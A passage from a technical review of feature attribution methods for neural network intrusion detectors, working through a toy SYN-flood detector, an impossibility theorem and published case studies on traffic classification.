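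The product is exact for a linear model. In a deeper network it is exact only as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. Setting the SYN rate to 0 switches h₁ off, and the score falls by 3, from 1 to −2, rather than by 6.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

The gradient and gradient times input both fail badly when a score has reached a ceiling. Take a detector with one input, the SYN rate x, and the score 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and stays at 1 above that. At x = 1 the slope is 0, so both methods assign the SYN rate an attribution of 0, even though it alone caused the alarm.

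Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the flow:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1, so the SYN rate receives the whole score. The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*. Each attribution is one column's contribution to the change in score along the line from the baseline to the flow.

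DeepLIFT reaches a similar answer in a single backward pass. It runs the baseline through the network, records every unit's value, and then propagates differences where LRP propagates values. With Δ for the difference between the flow and the baseline, its standard rule is:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (Δzⱼₖ / Δzₖ) · Rₖ

DeepLIFT starts its pass from *f(x)* − *f(x′)*. In the capped detector, the hidden unit's sum goes from 1 at the reference to −1 at the flow, and its output goes from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT therefore uses a slope of 0.5 for the ReLU, although the true slope at the flow is 0. The SYN rate again receives 1. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) gives this kind of saturation as the reason DeepLIFT uses reference values.

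DeepLIFT closely approximated integrated gradients in most of the networks that Ancona and colleagues tested. The exception was a recurrent network whose gates multiply values together. They illustrate the problem with multiplication using the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, with a zero baseline, its output is 4. Integrated gradients assign 8/3 to x₁ and 4/3 to x₂, while DeepLIFT in their formulation assigns 4 to each input, for a total of 8. DeepLIFT scores for an LSTM that reads packets may therefore not sum to the change in its output from the baseline.

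The toy detector has no gates and no ceiling, and with a zero baseline both methods give it (6, −4, −1), the same as gradient times input. They agree because the detector also has no biases. Moving along the line from zero therefore multiplies every column, and the sum at every hidden unit, by the same factor. No unit changes sign, so the slope stays constant and its average equals its final value.

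### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for computing them on models. Let *v(S)* be the score when only the columns in the set *S* are present. The value for column *i* is a weighted average of what it adds to every possible set of the others:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

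With these weights, the Shapley value of column *i* is the average change in the score when that column is added, taken over all orders in which the columns can be added one at a time.

For the toy detector, let an absent column have the value 0. Adding duration lowers the score by 1 regardless of order. The effects of the other two columns through h₁ depend on which is added first. If the SYN rate is added first, it raises the score by 6, and packet length then lowers it by 3. If packet length is added first, it has no effect through h₁ because h₁ is off, and the SYN rate then raises the score by only 3. Averaged over the two orders, the effects through h₁ are 4.5 for the SYN rate and −1.5 for packet length. Packet length also lowers the score by 1 through h₂, so the Shapley values for SYN rate, packet length and duration are (4.5, −2.5, −1).

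Integrated gradients gave (6, −4, −1) because the SYN rate and packet length grow together along the straight line, so packet length always cancels some of the SYN rate's effect. Shapley values also count the orders in which packet length is added early and has no effect on h₁. Both attributions are complete, and each is correct by its own definition, but they average over different hypothetical flows.

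An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of columns. With 80 columns there are about 10²⁴ subsets, so software has to sample them or exploit the structure of the model. The analyst also has to decide how to represent an absent column. Sarpong and Commey list three common choices: use a fixed reference value, average over values drawn from a reference distribution, or average over values that are likely given the columns that are present. When flow statistics are correlated, the last choice can assign credit to a column that the detector never uses. *Playing the Network Backward* distinguishes methods like these, which measure how columns affect the output, from LRP, which follows the score's route through the network.

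### Fitted local models

LIME fits a linear model to the detector's scores for many altered copies of a flow, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the fitted coefficients as attributions. With equal weights on all eight on-and-off versions of the toy flow, the fit gives coefficients of 4.5, −2.5 and −1, which happen to match the Shapley values, and a constant of 0.75. The fitted model therefore predicts a score of 1.75 for the original flow, whose true score is 1. LEMNA, which Guo and colleagues published in 2018 for security applications, uses a mixture of linear models so that it can follow a curved decision boundary, and encourages neighbouring inputs to have similar coefficients. This smoothing suits bytes or packets in sequence, but it has no obvious justification for a flow table, where duration may sit next to a flag count only because the software wrote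 the columns in that order.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies only to networks with convolutional layers. Each filter *k* in a chosen layer produces a map of values *Aᵏ*, one for every position *p* in the input. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over each map's *P* positions and uses the averages as weights:

αₖ = (1/P) Σ_p ∂f/∂Aᵏ_p

L_p = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ_p)

Suppose one filter has the values (0, 2, 1, 0) over four stretches of packets and an average slope of 0.5, and another has (1, 0, 1, 0) and an average slope of −1. The weighted sum is (−1, 1, −0.5, 0), and the ReLU leaves only the second stretch, with a value of 1. The result shows where in the flow the layer's evidence for the class lies. However, the ReLU discards evidence against the class, the remaining values do not add up to the score, and one position in a deep layer may cover dozens of bytes. Grad-CAM cannot be computed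 for the toy detector, which has no convolutional layer.

### What the baseline means for a flow

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all depend on the baseline, and gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero. Changing the baseline completely changes the explanation of the toy alarm. In the table below, the first row holds for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and the last two rows hold for those methods and Shapley values.

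| Baseline (SYN rate, length, duration) | Baseline's score | SYN rate | Packet length | Duration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| Benign flow (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Benign flow with long packets (0.5, 1, 0.5) | −3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |

The benign flow in the second row has the same packet length and duration as the flagged flow. Only the SYN rate differs, so it accounts for the whole gap of 3. Packet length still affects the detector as strongly as before, but it cannot explain a difference between two flows that share it. In the last row, the baseline resembles a large download. The flagged flow has much shorter packets, so packet length becomes the main reason for the alarm, although it was the main evidence against the alarm with the zero baseline.

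An analyst who asks why this flow raised an alarm is usually comparing it with ordinary traffic, so the last two rows fit the question better than the first. The analyst still has to choose which ordinary traffic to compare with, and in this example that choice determined the sign of the attribution.

Two papers that both report "integrated gradients with a zero baseline" may have made quite different comparisons, because the meaning of zero depends on how the data were scaled. A row of zeros is the average flow in a standardised table, but in a table scaled from 0 to 1 it combines each feature's minimum, and those values may never have occurred together in one flow.

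Ancona and colleagues defend zero as the usual baseline because a ReLU network without biases outputs exactly 0 there, and other networks often come close, but they also call the choice arbitrary. A score near 0 does not make an all-zero row neutral to a network engineer. Ancona and colleagues also note that the method cannot distinguish a missing value from a real value that equals the baseline. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values therefore give no credit to an unset flag, and neither does basic LRP.

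Averaging all the benign flows gives a baseline that represents ordinary traffic better, but it mixes protocols, which no real flow does. Using a real benign flow with the same protocol as the flagged one avoids this. Averaging the attributions over many such flows makes the result depend less on any one of them but takes more computation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of several methods for the same reason.

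### Why basic LRP equals gradient times input

Basic LRP gave the toy alarm relevance scores of (6, −4, −1), the same as gradient times input. The two methods also agree for every other ReLU network without biases, and the proof uses only the chain rule.

The claim is that every unit *k* has relevance *Rₖ = aₖgₖ*, where *aₖ* is the unit's value and *gₖ* is the slope of the score with respect to *aₖ*.

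1. At the output, the relevance is the score itself, and the slope of the score with respect to itself is 1. The claim holds there.
2. Suppose it holds for some layer, and take a unit *k* in that layer that is on. A ReLU that is on outputs its sum unchanged, so *aₖ = zₖ*. The basic rule sends unit *j* below it the amount (*aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ*) · *aₖgₖ*. The *zₖ* and *aₖ* cancel, which leaves *aⱼwⱼₖgₖ*.
3. A unit that is off has no relevance to send. It also stays off when *aⱼ* changes slightly, so it adds nothing to the slope.
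4. Adding up what *j* receives gives *aⱼ* times the sum of *wⱼₖgₖ* over the units that are on. By the chain rule, that sum is *gⱼ*. The claim therefore holds one layer down as well.

Repeating the last three steps down to the input gives *Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ*.

Following the paths through the network also shows the result. In a ReLU network without biases, the score is a sum over all paths whose units are active, and each path contributes its input times the weights along the path. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, give the general form of this sum, with separate terms for biases. The toy detector has four active paths. The SYN rate contributes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 through h₁. Packet length contributes 0.5 × (−2) × 3 = −3 through h₁ and 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = −1 through h₂, and duration contributes −1 through h₂. Basic LRP and gradient times input both give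 each input column the sum of the terms for the paths that start there.

The equality still holds with biases, provided that they keep their share of the relevance, because they only alter *zₖ*, which cancels in the second step. Ancona and colleagues prove it in this form, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already proved it for piecewise-linear networks as the stabiliser ε shrinks to 0. But with biases, LRP no longer matches DeepLIFT. On the capped detector, basic LRP assigns 0 to the SYN rate and the whole score to a bias, while DeepLIFT assigns 1 to the SYN rate. This example contradicts *Robust Explainability*, which calls DeepLIFT equivalent to gradient times input without stating any conditions.

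The activation function matters more. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its input sum is close to 0. LRP replaces the slope with the ratio of output to sum, which is about 50 at a sum of 0.01, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP produced no meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid units. Gibaru and Nyiri report that the equality also fails on ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier whose hidden values take both signs. *Playing the Network Backward* points out that the alpha-beta rule falls outside the unification, so the equality does not apply to LRP in general.

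Two later frameworks use the same equivalence. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) treats gradient times input as a first-order Taylor expansion around zero, and groups it with epsilon LRP among methods that do not fully account for interactions between inputs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) cites the earlier proof to place epsilon LRP in its scheme.

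On a ReLU network, basic LRP and gradient times input are the same calculation, so their agreement when explaining a traffic detector is no evidence for either method. A study that reports both as independent support counts the same result twice.

Basic LRP also jumps where the gradient does. For example, when all three columns of a flow are at 0.5, h₁ is exactly at its switching threshold. Lowering the SYN rate slightly switches the unit off and gives attributions of about (0, −1, −1). Raising it slightly switches the unit on and gives about (3, −4, −1), although the score is about −2 in both cases. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that basic LRP jumps at such points in general, while the positive-only rule stays continuous. Shapley values with a zero reference also stay continuous here, at about (1.5, −2.5, −1).

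### The impossibility theorem

Each method so far is right by its own definition, but that does not guarantee that a person who sees only the attributions can work out how the detector behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large class of methods, the person sometimes cannot.

The theorem concerns methods with two properties. One is completeness, here in a version where the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. The other is linearity, which means that when a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The argument then needs three conditions:

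- The person wants to know about behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a column a little would raise the score.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include some that behave in any chosen way near the input and bend freely elsewhere. Piecewise-linear functions suffice, and ReLU networks compute such functions.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.

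Under these conditions, no procedure that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to beat a random guess. Its lowest probability of correctly answering "yes", across all models for which yes is the right answer, and its lowest probability of correctly answering "no", across all other models, add up to at most 1. A coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time also reaches this limit, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

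A detector with a single column is enough to show why. Let the flow have the value 0.5, let the baseline be 0, and compare two detectors:

- A(x) = 2x
- B(x) = 6x − 8·ReLU(x − 0.25)

Detectors A and B both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the flow, so completeness forces the column's attribution to be 1 for both. Increasing the column to 0.6 raises A's score to 1.2 and lowers B's to 0.8. Someone who sees only the attribution of 1 therefore cannot tell which way the score will move. A detector with many columns can be the sum of one such function per column, and linearity then allows the same construction in each column separately.

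Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to practical tasks, including identifying spurious features (shortcuts, in a traffic detector) and recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would alter the verdict. A destination port with an attribution of 0 may still control the score, because a detector's response can rise and then fall back between the baseline port and the observed one.

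This is a worst-case result. It shows that complete and linear methods fail on some models, but not how often trained detectors resemble B. Integrated gradients will describe a detector well if it is nearly linear around the flow and all the way to the baseline, but the attributions alone aren't enough to tell whether a detector meets this condition.

The theorem does not directly cover basic LRP. In a network with biases, basic LRP isn't complete: applied to B, it gives the column −1 and the bias 2. In a network without biases it is complete, but the output of such a network changes at a constant rate along any line from zero, so the class contains neither B nor anything like it. Since basic LRP equals gradient times input, dividing each nonzero column's relevance by its value recovers the slope, which is 2 for A and −2 for B and so distinguishes them. The theorem does not cover the other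 rules either, for different reasons. The positive-only rule, for example, isn't linear. It gives (1, 0, 0) on the toy detector but (3, 0, 0) for the part 3h₁ alone. Linearity would require the explanation of −h₂ to give the SYN rate −2, but h₂ doesn't use the SYN rate.

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, but this helps little. Bilodeau and colleagues find that the gradient succeeds only when the question is very local. For example, B's slope of −2 implies that lowering the column from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the score to 1.8, but the score actually falls to 0.6.

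### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues favour stating the task precisely and then querying the model. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether slightly longer packets would weaken the toy alarm can run the detector at packet lengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The scores are 1.8, 1 and 0.2, so longer packets do weaken it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluation of this kind can answer questions on which complete and linear attributions fail, given enough evaluations for the precision required.

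Running a flow-table detector on a thousand edited rows takes only a moment, but choosing which rows to test is harder. Many edited rows could not occur in real traffic, and testing all combinations of 80 columns is impractical, so an analyst needs some idea of where to look. Attributions can still help by suggesting which columns to test.

One could also restrict the models, for example by limiting how quickly the detector's slope may change. This would exclude many of the functions the proof depends on, which bend sharply at points away from the flow. An engineer would have to establish the limit for each detector. If a method drops completeness or linearity, as basic LRP does in networks with biases, the theorem no longer applies, but the method gains no guarantee.

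Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of method as a modelling decision and ask studies to report the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, and the other assumptions behind the choice. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. If studies reported these assumptions, readers could understand why explanations disagree, but the analyst could not decide from the assumptions alone whether to block the machine.

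*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that every pair is put in order. This bears on flow tables, which have correlated columns. The proof relies on equally good models that use different features. Suppose that training produces one detector that relies on mean packet length and, with another random seed, an equally accurate one that relies on the almost identical average packet size. A faithful ranking must put a different column first for each detector, so it cannot also be stable, because a stable ranking must put the same column first for both. Leaving the pair tied avoids this conflict, and an analyst could do that by treating such columns as one group.

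### A correct total and its parts

Completeness is what makes an attribution look like an account of the score, so we check how much it guarantees on the toy detector. We can set one or more of the three columns to zero in seven ways. In each case, the predicted fall in the score is the sum of the attribution values of the zeroed columns.

| Columns set to zero | Actual fall | Predicted by (6, −4, −1) | Predicted by (4.5, −2.5, −1) |
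|---|---|---|---|
| SYN rate | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Packet length | −4 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Duration | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| SYN rate, packet length | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SYN rate, duration | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Packet length, duration | −5 | −5 | −3.5 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness guarantees a correct prediction only in the last row. Basic LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients correctly predict four of the other six rows, but fail when the SYN rate is removed and packet length is kept. Shapley values correctly predict only two, but their largest error is 1.5, compared with 3 for the other methods. As with the two features of the Heartbleed detector, no set of attributions fits every removal. To match the effects of removing each feature alone, the attributions would have to be 3, −4 and −1, which add up to −2 rather than the required 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none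 of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every subset of inputs unless the model behaves linearly.

Adding 10 to one feature's score in a complete attribution and subtracting 10 from another's leaves the total unchanged. So even when a tool's scores account for the entire alarm, the scores for the SYN rate and the packet length may each still be wrong for the change an analyst has in mind.

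## What people have read from relevance maps of network traffic

Since 2017, researchers have applied attribution methods to neural networks that classify Tor traffic, encrypted packets, mobile apps and industrial commands, to infer what those networks had learned. Only some used LRP, and few tested their conclusions. When a conclusion looks doubtful, the cause is often the propagation rule, the preprocessing or the choice of comparison.

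### The first cells of a Tor connection

Tor hides which website a person visits by passing the traffic through a chain of relays. An observer between the user and the first relay sees only encrypted 512-byte cells, but their order and direction can reveal the website. Oh, Sunkam and Hopper (2017), in *p-FP*, trained networks to carry out this attack, called website fingerprinting, and used LRP to find which cells mattered.

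For this analysis they used 90 recorded visits to each of 100 popular websites. Each input had 784 positions, with 1 for each cell the user sent, −1 for each cell the user received and 0 for padding. Their network for inputs of this size was fully connected, with two hidden layers. They applied the w-squared rule, added up the relevance at each position over ten runs and found more relevance on early cells than on late ones. They took this as support for cutting off the ends of long traces. They saw no clear difference in relevance between sent cells, received cells and padding, so they could not tell which direction mattered most.

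The result about direction probably reflects the rule more than the network, because the w-squared rule divides relevance using squared weights alone. Oh and colleagues give the formula for layers in general, and if every layer uses it, all traces get the same map for a given output, apart from a scale factor. In the toy detector, the output weights of 3 and −1 would split the score 9 to 1 between h₁ and h₂. The SYN rate, packet length and duration would then receive 45%, 50% and 5% of the score for every flow, including one with no SYN packets. Such a rule can show whether a sent cell matters more than a received one only indirectly, if sent cells tend to fall at positions with large weights.

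The weights differ between positions, so the greater relevance of early cells reflects something about the trained network. However, short traces are padded with zeros at the end, and when an input is 0, only regularisation changes its weight, by shrinking it. Late positions could therefore have small weights because few traces reach them, even if late cells are informative when they occur. Oh and colleagues gave their convolutional network the first 2,500 cells, so later cells may well have been useful to that model. Training the same network on traces of several lengths would test the conclusion directly.

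### An alarm compared with normal traffic

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and valves, and their traffic is unusually regular. Researchers who adapted LRP to these networks in 2020 argued that relevance computed from an alarm's own values does little to explain an intrusion, because an input can add as much to the "normal" score as to the "attack" score. Suppose that the duration adds 5 to both scores, while a value written to a controller adds 2 to the attack score only. LRP on the attack score ranks the duration first, although it doesn't affect which score is higher.

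Their method propagates a difference instead:

1. Find the hidden layer in which a given attack class stands out most clearly from other traffic.
2. When an alarm of that class comes in, use this layer's output to pick a normal record for comparison.
3. Compute how much every unit differs between the two records, and pass the difference in the output back to the inputs. Each input's share depends on its own difference multiplied by a slope.

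The last step counts both the rise in the attack score and the fall in the normal score. The method resembles DeepLIFT with a benign baseline, except that the baseline changes from one alarm to the next. A simpler remedy for the example above is to explain the attack score minus the normal score, which makes the duration's two contributions cancel without any comparison record. Using a comparison record also shows how the alarm differs from ordinary traffic.

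The researchers also changed the scaling of the inputs. Attackers often write extreme values to an industrial controller, and rescaling a column to run from 0 to 1 then squeezes the normal values into a narrow band. The researchers split such a column in two, one for the normal range and one for values outside it. Explanations can then show whether an extreme value or a small change within the normal range was relevant.

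They reported that the method greatly narrowed down what an analyst had to examine but could not pinpoint the cause of an intrusion. Negative values were hard to interpret, and they expected the errors from approximating the slopes to grow with the size of the network.

### Locating bytes in an unknown protocol

Some industrial protocols have no public specification, which makes it hard to design features by hand. In *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks*, Kopp (2021) trained an autoencoder on fragments of raw traffic, which required no knowledge of the protocol. The compressed code did not effectively improve other anomaly detectors, but the autoencoder could detect anomalies from its own reconstruction error. Kopp also investigated using LRP to find the relevant areas of the raw input and add them to alerts.

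A map of this kind can show an analyst where to look, but in an undocumented protocol it cannot show what the marked bytes mean. A high score on bytes 40 to 47, for example, could fall on a valve command, a counter or a checksum. Photographs rarely pose this problem, because a person can usually recognise the object under a heatmap. To interpret the bytes, the analyst could compare them with the same positions in ordinary messages or ask an engineer who knows the equipment.

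### Headers, payloads and a retrained classifier

In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification* (2022), Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues examined a convolutional network that assigns single packets to a type of traffic or an application. They wanted to know why it often mistook email and chat for file transfer. Preprocessing had removed each packet's Ethernet header, replaced its IP addresses with zeros, and padded or truncated it to 1,500 bytes. They scored the bytes with the plain gradient, not LRP, and displayed the scores in the grid that packet-inspection tools use.

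The highest scores fell on the headers. In one email packet that the network classified as file transfer with 99% confidence, they fell on the IP addresses, which were all zeros. Garcia and colleagues speculated that the network might have learned to treat the zeros, together with some other features, as a sign of file transfer. But every packet has the same zeros there, so they can't help separate email from file transfer. The plain gradient can be large at a position whose value never changes in the data, because it measures how the output would respond if the value did change. Gradient times input and basic LRP would both have given these bytes a score of 0.

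Another high score fell on the first byte of the remaining packet, which Garcia and colleagues identified as the field that signals network congestion. A classifier that relied on this field would have learned the state of the network at the time of recording, which may differ from the state of the network where someone deploys the classifier. In a standard IPv4 header, however, the first byte holds the protocol version and header length, and the congestion bits are in the second byte. An engineer who misread the position by one byte would examine the wrong field, even if the attribution method were perfect.

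They did test the idea that the network relied on headers, by training a new network on only the first 60 bytes of each packet. They compared the two networks by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of packets assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of packets belonging to a class that are assigned to it).

| Task | Average F1, relative to the original | Speed | Size |
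|---|---|---|---|
| Type of traffic | 1.02 times | 22 times faster | 11 times smaller |
| Application | 1.04 times | 34 times faster | 20 times smaller |

This is a good reason to drop most of the payload, but it does not show that the original network ignored the payload. The network could have used payload patterns that duplicated information in the headers. The 60 bytes also include 20 bytes of payload when the IP and TCP headers have their minimum length of 20 bytes each.

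Retraining also did not fix the fault that had prompted the investigation. Precision rose from 0.12 to 0.14 for ordinary email and fell from 0.25 to 0.20 for ordinary chat. The maps led to a much smaller and faster classifier, but the reason for the confusion remained unknown.

Rankings can help shrink a detector whether or not they are faithful to it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues ranked input columns by attribution, removed the low-ranked ones and retrained several classifiers. With a protocol-aware version of integrated gradients, they removed 90.5% of the inputs with a median F1 loss of 0.89 points. Conventional methods removed 80.6% with a loss of 0.69 to 0.87 points. Two of these methods, chi-squared and information gain, compare columns with the labels without using a detector, so faithfulness can't explain why their rankings worked.

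### Hiding the server's name

When an app opens a connection encrypted with TLS, its first message normally includes the server's name in plain text. In *Analyzing the Impact of Encryption on Traffic Classification through Explainable AI* (2025), Di Monda, Nascita and colleagues investigated how much a classifier of mobile apps depends on this name. The classifier reads the first 512 bytes of payload and four values for each of the first 10 packets. It first learns from a large collection of app traffic, then has to recognise nine apps from only 25 labelled flows per app.

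Di Monda and colleagues explained the model's output using integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. In one Zoom flow, bytes in the server name www3.zoom.us had high scores, peaking at 6% of the total, but the last part of the name had negative scores. They suggest that this part appears in the traffic of several apps and so doesn't help to recognise Zoom. This is a reasonable guess, and replacing only those bytes could test it.

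They also altered the name in three ways and measured the classifier's F1, which was 82.28% on unaltered traffic.

| Change to the server name | Effect on the other bytes | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with random values | None | −0.62% |
| Remove the whole field | Later bytes move into the 512-byte window | Negligible |
| Pad it to 255 random bytes | Later bytes move out of the window | −3.49% |

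The name therefore mattered little to overall performance, despite its high scores in the Zoom flow. Both can be true because the map describes one flow, and the classifier can often recognise an app from other bytes or from the sizes and timing of its packets. The larger loss in the last row does not measure the name's importance, because in the Zoom flow the padding also pushed more than 200 other bytes out of the window, including part of a high-scoring region near byte 300.

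The maps also explain a slightly different output from the one the classifier acts on. To isolate the payload, Di Monda and colleagues set all the packet values to zero before computing the attributions. The scores therefore divide up the probability that the network outputs when it receives these bytes with a blank packet sequence. If the packet values normally change how the network uses the bytes, the map won't show that effect.

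They then compared Webex flows that use TLS 1.3 with flows that use older versions. The TLS 1.3 flows had a more regular pattern of scores, which they attributed to encryption, believing that TLS 1.3 encrypts the whole first message. But TLS 1.3 leaves the server's name in that message in plain text. Hiding it requires a separate extension, Encrypted Client Hello, which was still experimental when these flows were recorded in 2021. Most of the flows probably exposed the name, and the different patterns may reflect a different message layout. Di Monda and colleagues plan to compare several attribution methods, including LRP, but this would not show whether encryption caused the difference, since all the methods would be applied to the same flows.

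### Sensible features as evidence

Researchers often just check whether the top-ranked features make sense. Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, did this for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, which refines the output of their intrusion detector. On CIC-IDS-2017, LIME repeatedly ranked features such as the responding machine's initial TCP window size and the largest forward packet highly. They take this as evidence that the forest relies on meaningful signs of abnormal traffic "rather than spurious correlations".

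A list of sensible features can't support that view. The initial window size depends partly on a machine's operating system, so in a dataset with few machines it may identify the victim rather than the attack. Alzubi and Stahl also found that the explanations were still interpretable for attacks the forest had misclassified. They rightly see this as useful for debugging, since the explanations show which features contributed to the error. But it also means that a readable explanation isn't evidence that the forest classified the traffic correctly.

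They checked the forest's overall behaviour by training a single decision tree to imitate it, and the tree matched more than 99% of the forest's classifications. This is strong evidence that the tree predicts the forest's output, but weaker evidence that it uses the columns in the same way. Because flow statistics are strongly correlated, the tree can split on one column where the forest mostly uses another and still agree with it on almost every flow.

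### What practitioners want from an explanation

Even a faithful map may not help the person handling the alarm. In *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each, including seven who worked on intrusion detection and four who analysed alerts. To prompt discussion, the researchers showed examples of four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases and the relevant history of the suspicious object.

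The participants thought highlighted features would help them understand a model and check that it was correct. To investigate an incident and decide what to do, they also wanted context, such as links to earlier events, tools for querying the data, and an account of how the attacker's behaviour had changed. Some worried that explanations would overload analysts with information or mislead them.

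In the toy alarm, relevance scores of 6, −4 and −1 point to the SYN rate, which helps an engineer who is checking the detector. But an analyst has to find out which machine sent the packets, whether it has done so before and whether the server is still responding. The detector's three inputs don't contain that information, so no attribution method can recover it from them.

For most participants, correct classification mattered at least as much as usability, and false alarms were a serious problem. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, and practitioners likewise reported high rates of false alarms. Although the logic of hand-written rules is fully visible, the interview participants did not always find them easier to interpret than machine learning, especially when the rules were complex or someone else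 had written them.

Interviews like these record opinions, and Mink and colleagues do not generalise from their small sample. Their examples were short statements, such as one linking a file to a known malicious server, not relevance maps of the participants' own alarms. Finding out whether a map leads to better decisions would require an experiment, which could give analysts the same alarms with a real map, a scrambled map or no map, and compare how quickly and accurately they respond. If the scrambled map helped as much as the real one, the real map's benefit could not come from its content.

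Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, present EXP-SEC, a framework that explains alerts in a way that fits analysts' domain knowledge. This could make explanations easier to use, but it could also mislead analysts when the detector has learned something they would not expect. For example, explaining the port-only Heartbleed detector's alerts in terms of how the attack works would seem familiar to analysts but would be wrong, because the detector uses only the port.

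### Turning explanations into defence rules

When an explanation leads to a firewall rule, an operator can measure the effects. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) built *xNIDS*, a system that explains a detector's alarms and generates defence rules from the explanations. They applied it to four detectors, two based on autoencoders and two on recurrent networks.

Wei and colleagues considered LRP, integrated gradients and similar methods unsuitable for this task because header fields depend on one another and a detector's output for one packet often depends on earlier packets. The second objection is only partly fair to LRP, which can pass relevance back to earlier packets in a recurrent network that reads them in sequence. But Kitsune, one of the autoencoder detectors, receives running statistics that software has already computed from earlier packets. A backward pass through the network ends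 at those statistics and can't identify which packets produced them.

Their system works in four steps:

1. **Find the relevant history.** Give the detector a limited number of past inputs and compare its score with the original. If the scores differ too much, double the number; if they are close enough, halve it. Then leave out inputs from particular hosts or protocols, as long as the score stays close to the original.
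2. **Sample around it.** Create altered versions of the remaining inputs, concentrating on the most recent ones, which are likely to have the most influence.
3. **Fit a simple model.** Put related fields into groups and fit a model to the detector's responses, with a penalty that removes whole groups as well as single fields.
4. **Write the rule.** Turn the remaining fields into a general rule and translate it for the defence tool, such as the iptables firewall or a switch that uses OpenFlow.

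The explanation of an attack might highlight an address, a port and the TCP protocol. A rule that blocks all TCP packets would stop the attack but also most legitimate traffic, while a rule that matches only the observed flow would miss the attacker's next connection. The system therefore lets operators set the rule's scope and add security constraints, so the rule's effect depends on these settings as well as on the explanation.

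Wei and colleagues report that their explanations were better than those of earlier methods on fidelity, sparsity, completeness and stability, and that the rules worked against various attacks on four real defence tools. The system's own developers made this comparison, but rules are easier for others to check than heatmaps because an operator can replay recorded traffic and count the attack packets and the legitimate packets that a rule blocks.

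A successful rule doesn't show that the explanation was faithful, because blocking the attacker's address will stop the attack even if the detector never used the address. A faithful explanation can also produce a poor rule. For the Heartbleed detector, it would lead to a rule that blocks port 444, which would stop every Heartbleed attack in a replay of CIC-IDS-2017 but wouldn't protect a web server on port 443.

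## How removal tests measure faithfulness

When Di Monda and colleagues overwrote a server name that had high attribution scores, their classifier barely lost any accuracy. A removal test does this systematically. It replaces inputs in an order set by their attributions, runs the detector again and compares the change in output with the change the explanation implied. Removing an input means replacing its value, because the detector needs a value for every input.

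### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion curve, also known as pixel flipping, comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, rank the regions r₁ to r_L of an image from most to least relevant and overwrite them one after another:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

The function *g* overwrites one region. They record the score after every step and summarise the curve by the area over it, averaged over many images:

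AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

If the score falls steeply at the start, the area above the deletion curve is large. The curve therefore shows whether the explanation ranks the inputs that support the score above the others.

Basic LRP gave the toy SYN-flood alarm relevances of 6 for the SYN rate, −4 for packet length and −1 for duration. Setting the columns to zero from highest to lowest relevance (SYN rate, duration, packet length) moves the score from 1 to −2, −1 and 0. The falls from the original score are 3, 2 and 1, so the area is 6/4 = 1.5. Across all six possible orders, the average area is 0 and the highest is 1.5.

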